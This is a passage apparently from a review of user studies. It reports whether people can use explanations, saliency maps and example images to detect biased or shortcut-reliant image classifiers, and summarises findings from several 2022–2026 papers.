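People can misread accurate maps too. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people graphs of artificial data with highlighted regions and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. They had programmed the AI, so they could control exactly how much of the highlighting was correct. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, people predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. But even with perfect highlighting, only some did well above chance, and some who predicted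 accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. An auditor could likewise predict a model's behavior accurately and still name the wrong shortcut.

People may also notice a shortcut but not object to it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 participants to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was apparently relying on that background, which was irrelevant to the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

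Participants gave the AI almost the same average rating whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only five of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, and 14 clearly preferred identical ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied between images, participants rated the AI higher if the background matched, so they were rewarding the pattern that a shortcut would produce. The participants were not railway or AI experts, who might judge differently.

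*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study with 1,150 participants, some of whom saw maps that highlighted whatever catches the eye in a picture and were computed without the classifier. They were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than participants who saw no explanation. If attribution maps mostly highlight what stands out, as Clark and colleagues found, they could mislead users in a similar way.

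*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. It compared five ways of displaying explanations of biased models, including SHAP and LIME. The better non-experts understood a display, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model. Telling people about shortcuts may also help. Participants in the user study of *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) read about a wolf classifier that relied on snow before they started marking suspicious concepts, so the study cannot show what they would have noticed unprompted.

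Showing people pictures with the classifier's predictions may work as well as showing them an explanation. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), 240 people tried to work out which attributes of artificial pictures a deliberately biased classifier used. Those who saw only a selection of pictures with the classifier's predictions did better than those who saw automatically discovered concepts, and not significantly worse than those who saw edited counterfactual pictures.
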